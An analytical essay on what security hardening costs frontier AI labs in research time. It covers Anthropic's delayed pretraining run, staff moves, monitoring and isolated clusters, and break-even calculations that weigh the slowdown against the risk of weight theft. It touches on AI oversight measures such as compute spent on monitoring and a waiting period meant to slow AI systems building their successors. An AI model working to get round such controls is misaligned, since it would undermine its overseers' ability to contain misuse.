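In the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining its next frontier base model "for more than a month", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, and later stages build on the base model it produces. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow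 our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

The filing describes a training run that started late, though NDTV reported that Anthropic had "paused training". A late start probably wastes less chip time than a pause halfway through a run, because a company that hasn't started can give the chips other work, while a pause can leave them idle.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more detail in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Tech Trenches treats the two disclosures as one delay, which seems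 right because the lengths fit and the run was due to start soon after the filing. But the prospectus, as reported, gives only theft as the reason, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to weight security.

The delay could set research back by more than six weeks or by less. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some but by no means all of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway.

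Outsiders can't confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original start date. Tech Trenches, which otherwise criticizes the essay harshly, believes Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but the only source for its length is Anthropic. The 15.9% rise in the share price on the day of the essay is not good evidence either, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

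Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the lead over a US rival. It is 12 to 23% of the lead over Chinese developers.

Losing a week of research also sets a lab back further than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

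Some of Anthropic's other delays have little to do with theft. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic lost customers more than research time, because its staff were already using the model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait takes research time, but its purpose is to slow AI systems in building their successors.

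### One-off and standing costs

Some delays from hardening happen once, when a company moves to a new system or holds up a run, while others continue for as long as the control is in place.

Anthropic has spent a good deal of staff time on one-off hardening work. By November, besides the engineers it moved in April, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. The company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

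| Cost | Type | What is known about its size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's late pretraining run | One-off | At least six weeks, partly for alignment |
| OpenAI's training pauses | One-off | Two weeks in summer, 11 days from September |
| Anthropic staff moved to security and safety work | One-off | About 150 in April, then dozens, then over 100; lost research not measured |
| Repairs and new clusters at Anthropic | One-off | 18,000 issues fixed; time not published |
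| Computing power for monitoring | Standing | At OpenAI, roughly 20% of the inference monitored |
| Waiting periods for packages | Standing | Often a few days per release; effect on research not measured |
| Approvals | Standing | No figure from either company |
| Isolated clusters | Standing | Anthropic measured lost productivity in prototypes but did not publish it |
| Lost collaboration | Standing | Staff accounts only |

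Most of the measured losses of research time are ones that calendars or computers record automatically. The unmeasured losses could easily be larger. A 5% slowdown loses about 18 days a year, so the total loss exceeds that of a single six-week delay after a little over two years.

RAND's estimates of the burden of the stricter levels, SL4 and SL5, are only qualitative. Staff accounts also give little detail. The person who told the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's tenting usefully described how it felt to work under it, but did not say how many days a project lost.

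Such complaints are hard to turn into a percentage because a delay only slows research when it leaves somebody idle. Suppose a project involves 20 days of work and needs four approvals that take half a day each. If the researcher can do nothing while she waits, the project takes 22 days, a slowdown of 10%. If she has a second project to work on, she loses very little.

An agent that waits for a person loses more. If it works for an hour and then waits half an hour for approval, it spends a third of its time waiting. A company can start other agents on other tasks, but if each step depends on the last one, extra agents don't help. Standing approvals may therefore cost more as agents do more of the research, unless the company lets software approve the routine requests. (These figures are invented.)

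A company could measure the total research time lost to hardening by randomly assigning similar projects to its strict and ordinary clusters and comparing how long they take. Anthropic's prototype clusters would suit this well, and publishing the result would give attackers almost no useful information.

Secrecy also hinders independent evaluation, because the rules that keep a training method from spies can keep it from evaluators too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, but that both have fallen short, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

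### A break-even calculation

Suppose security controls slow a company's research by 10% for as long as they are in place. The company then loses 0.10 × 365 = 36.5 days of research a year. Suppose also that the company is 120 days ahead of its nearest rival and that theft of its weights would erase the whole lead.

If the controls reduce the yearly chance of theft by d, they save an average of 120 × d days a year. The company breaks even when 120 × d = 36.5, so d is about 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

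A 30-point reduction is a high bar, since no control can achieve it when the risk starts below 30%. A company that puts its yearly chance of theft at 20% would turn down even perfect protection that took this much research time, if it cared only about its lead.

But a thief can also use the weights to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or in work on a biological weapon. This harm can be measured in the same unit as the lead, as the number of days of research it would be worth giving up to prevent it. If that number is 360, the total loss from a theft is 480 days, and the break-even reduction falls to 36.5 ÷ 480, or 7.6 percentage points. The table gives the break-even reduction in the yearly chance of theft, in percentage points, for other assumptions.

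| Slowdown | Days lost a year | Lead only (120 days) | Lead plus harm worth 360 days | Lead plus harm worth 1,080 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 7.3 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 18.3 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 36.5 | 30.4 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 73 | 60.8 | 15.2 | 6.1 |

Reducing the slowdown from controls lowers the threshold as effectively as raising the estimate of the harm. Cutting the slowdown from 10% to 2% reduces the lead-only figure from 30 points to 6, as would keeping the slowdown at 10% and estimating the harm at 480 days.

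One-off delays fit the same calculation if we spread them over the years the protection lasts. A six-week delay that improves security for three years averages 14 days a year, so to be worthwhile on lead alone it has to cut the yearly chance of theft by about 12 percentage points. If attackers find a way round the new protection after one year, the required cut is 35 points.

Which column applies depends on who is deciding. Most victims of a stolen model would be strangers to the company, so a company that considers only its own interests belongs near the lead-only column and a government belongs further to the right. Anthropic falls somewhere between them. Its directors must weigh the interests of shareholders and other affected people along with the company's public-benefit purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a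 Month* (2026). The prospectus includes a warning that these duties may conflict with financial performance.

### Where the calculation is crude

The simple version counts the 36.5 lost days in full even if somebody steals the weights anyway. But if theft would wipe out the lead, it would also wipe out the days gained by going without controls. Comparing the average lead at the end of the year corrects for this. Without controls, the average is 120 × (1 − p) days, where p is the yearly chance of theft. With controls, the slowdown shortens the lead by 36.5 days and the chance of theft falls by d, so the average is 83.5 × (1 − p + d) days.

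At a 50% chance of theft, the two are equal when the controls cut the risk by 22 points. At 80%, a cut of 9 points is enough. The higher the chance of theft, the less the controls have to reduce it to be worthwhile, which the simple version doesn't show. At about 30%, the corrected version gives the same answer as before, that the controls would have to be perfect.

Both versions assume that a theft erases the entire lead, which is probably too pessimistic. A rival needs the computing power to run the stolen model, and if it steals the weights in March, it still has a March model in December, when the developer has a newer one. A criminal group that steals the weights may not be a competitor. In these cases the developer loses less of its lead, and the argument for controls depends more on preventing misuse.

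The slowdown also reduces the lead only if rivals don't slow down too. If every US company adopted the same controls, none would fall behind the others, although all might lose ground to developers abroad. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions to slow down. Amodei's essay moves in this direction by calling for a law that would require companies to assess security risks before they train a frontier model. Tech Trenches objects that a rich company can easily absorb this overhead, but a smaller lab would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

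The calculation also treats the controls as a package. Physical login keys barely slow people down and probably stop a lot of attacks, while an isolated network slows them down far more and mainly adds protection against the strongest attackers. A company should evaluate each control separately, because a package can justify the lost research time overall even if one of its controls doesn't.

The chance of theft is the least reliable input, because nobody has good data on it. The calculation is therefore most useful for working out what a company must believe about theft if it refuses a given control. For instance, a company that rejects a control that slows research by 2% must think that the control would cut the yearly risk of theft by less than about 6 percentage points and that misuse hardly matters.

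### Speed against security

People who would rather keep moving fast have a serious argument that a careful company may slow itself down to keep its weights safe and still see a less careful rival build something as dangerous without stealing anything. Amodei himself thinks that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

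RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses rough odds to argue that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful company moves quickly and only 60% when another company does. To extend his example, suppose strict controls make the careful company 10 percentage points more likely to lose first place. That lowers the chance of a good outcome by two points, so the controls would have to prevent enough theft to raise it by at least two points.

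Speed also matters commercially. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay for safety when it addresses investors. A month later Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Both accounts may be sincere, but a company under this kind of pressure has a reason to look first for the controls that slow research least.

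Better models can also help with defence. Amodei said that 18,000 issues was representative of the results of AI-driven searches for flaws across the industry. A company that falls far behind would have to search its systems with a weaker model than its attackers may have.

This is a good reason to avoid needless delay, but it doesn't justify leaving a company's weights exposed. Moving faster makes the weights more valuable to a thief, so the benefits of speed depend on keeping them secure. Delay may also do less harm than Amodei suggests, since thezvi thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei says.

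Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, rejects the premise of the race. He argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. He is mainly concerned with whether superintelligent AI can be aligned, and theft is a side issue. But if he is right, companies have to slow down by much more than 10% anyway, and they could do much of the security work in that time with little further delay.

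The reply to the argument from speed is that a lead is worth less if someone can steal it. The corrected calculation supports this when theft is likely. With an 80% chance of theft, a 120-day lead is worth only 24 days on average at the end of the year. RogerDearnaley argues that the danger may be growing because US companies have made distillation harder for Chinese developers, which makes theft relatively more attractive to them. He offers no evidence that attempts have increased, but developers who can no longer easily distill models can be expected to consider stealing them.

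This reply is much weaker when theft is unlikely. At a 10% annual chance of theft, the same lead is worth 108 days without controls and at most 83.5 days with controls that slow research by 10%. A company that believed theft was this unlikely would do better to keep its pace, unless it also counted the harm from misuse. Much of the dispute depends on the probability of theft, which neither side can measure.

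The most practical way to reduce the research time lost to security is to make security measures easier to work with. Anthropic is replacing outside software packages with its own versions, which Claude helps to write. Researchers who use these no longer have to wait before adopting a new release or trust that an outside maintainer's account is secure. The work takes time at first but can save more later. If a company spends 42 days on better tools and the ongoing slowdown drops from 10% to 4%, it saves about 22 days a year and makes up the time spent in just under two years.

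In-house software has its own flaws, though, and fewer outsiders will look for them. It also can't replace a tool that someone outside the lab has just released.

Some security measures work by imposing a delay, so a tool that shortened the delay would weaken them. RAND's 24-hour wait for changes to sensitive code at SL4 is one example. Good tools can remove the time people spend finding the right form, searching for an approver or rebuilding an environment, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the total delay that is.
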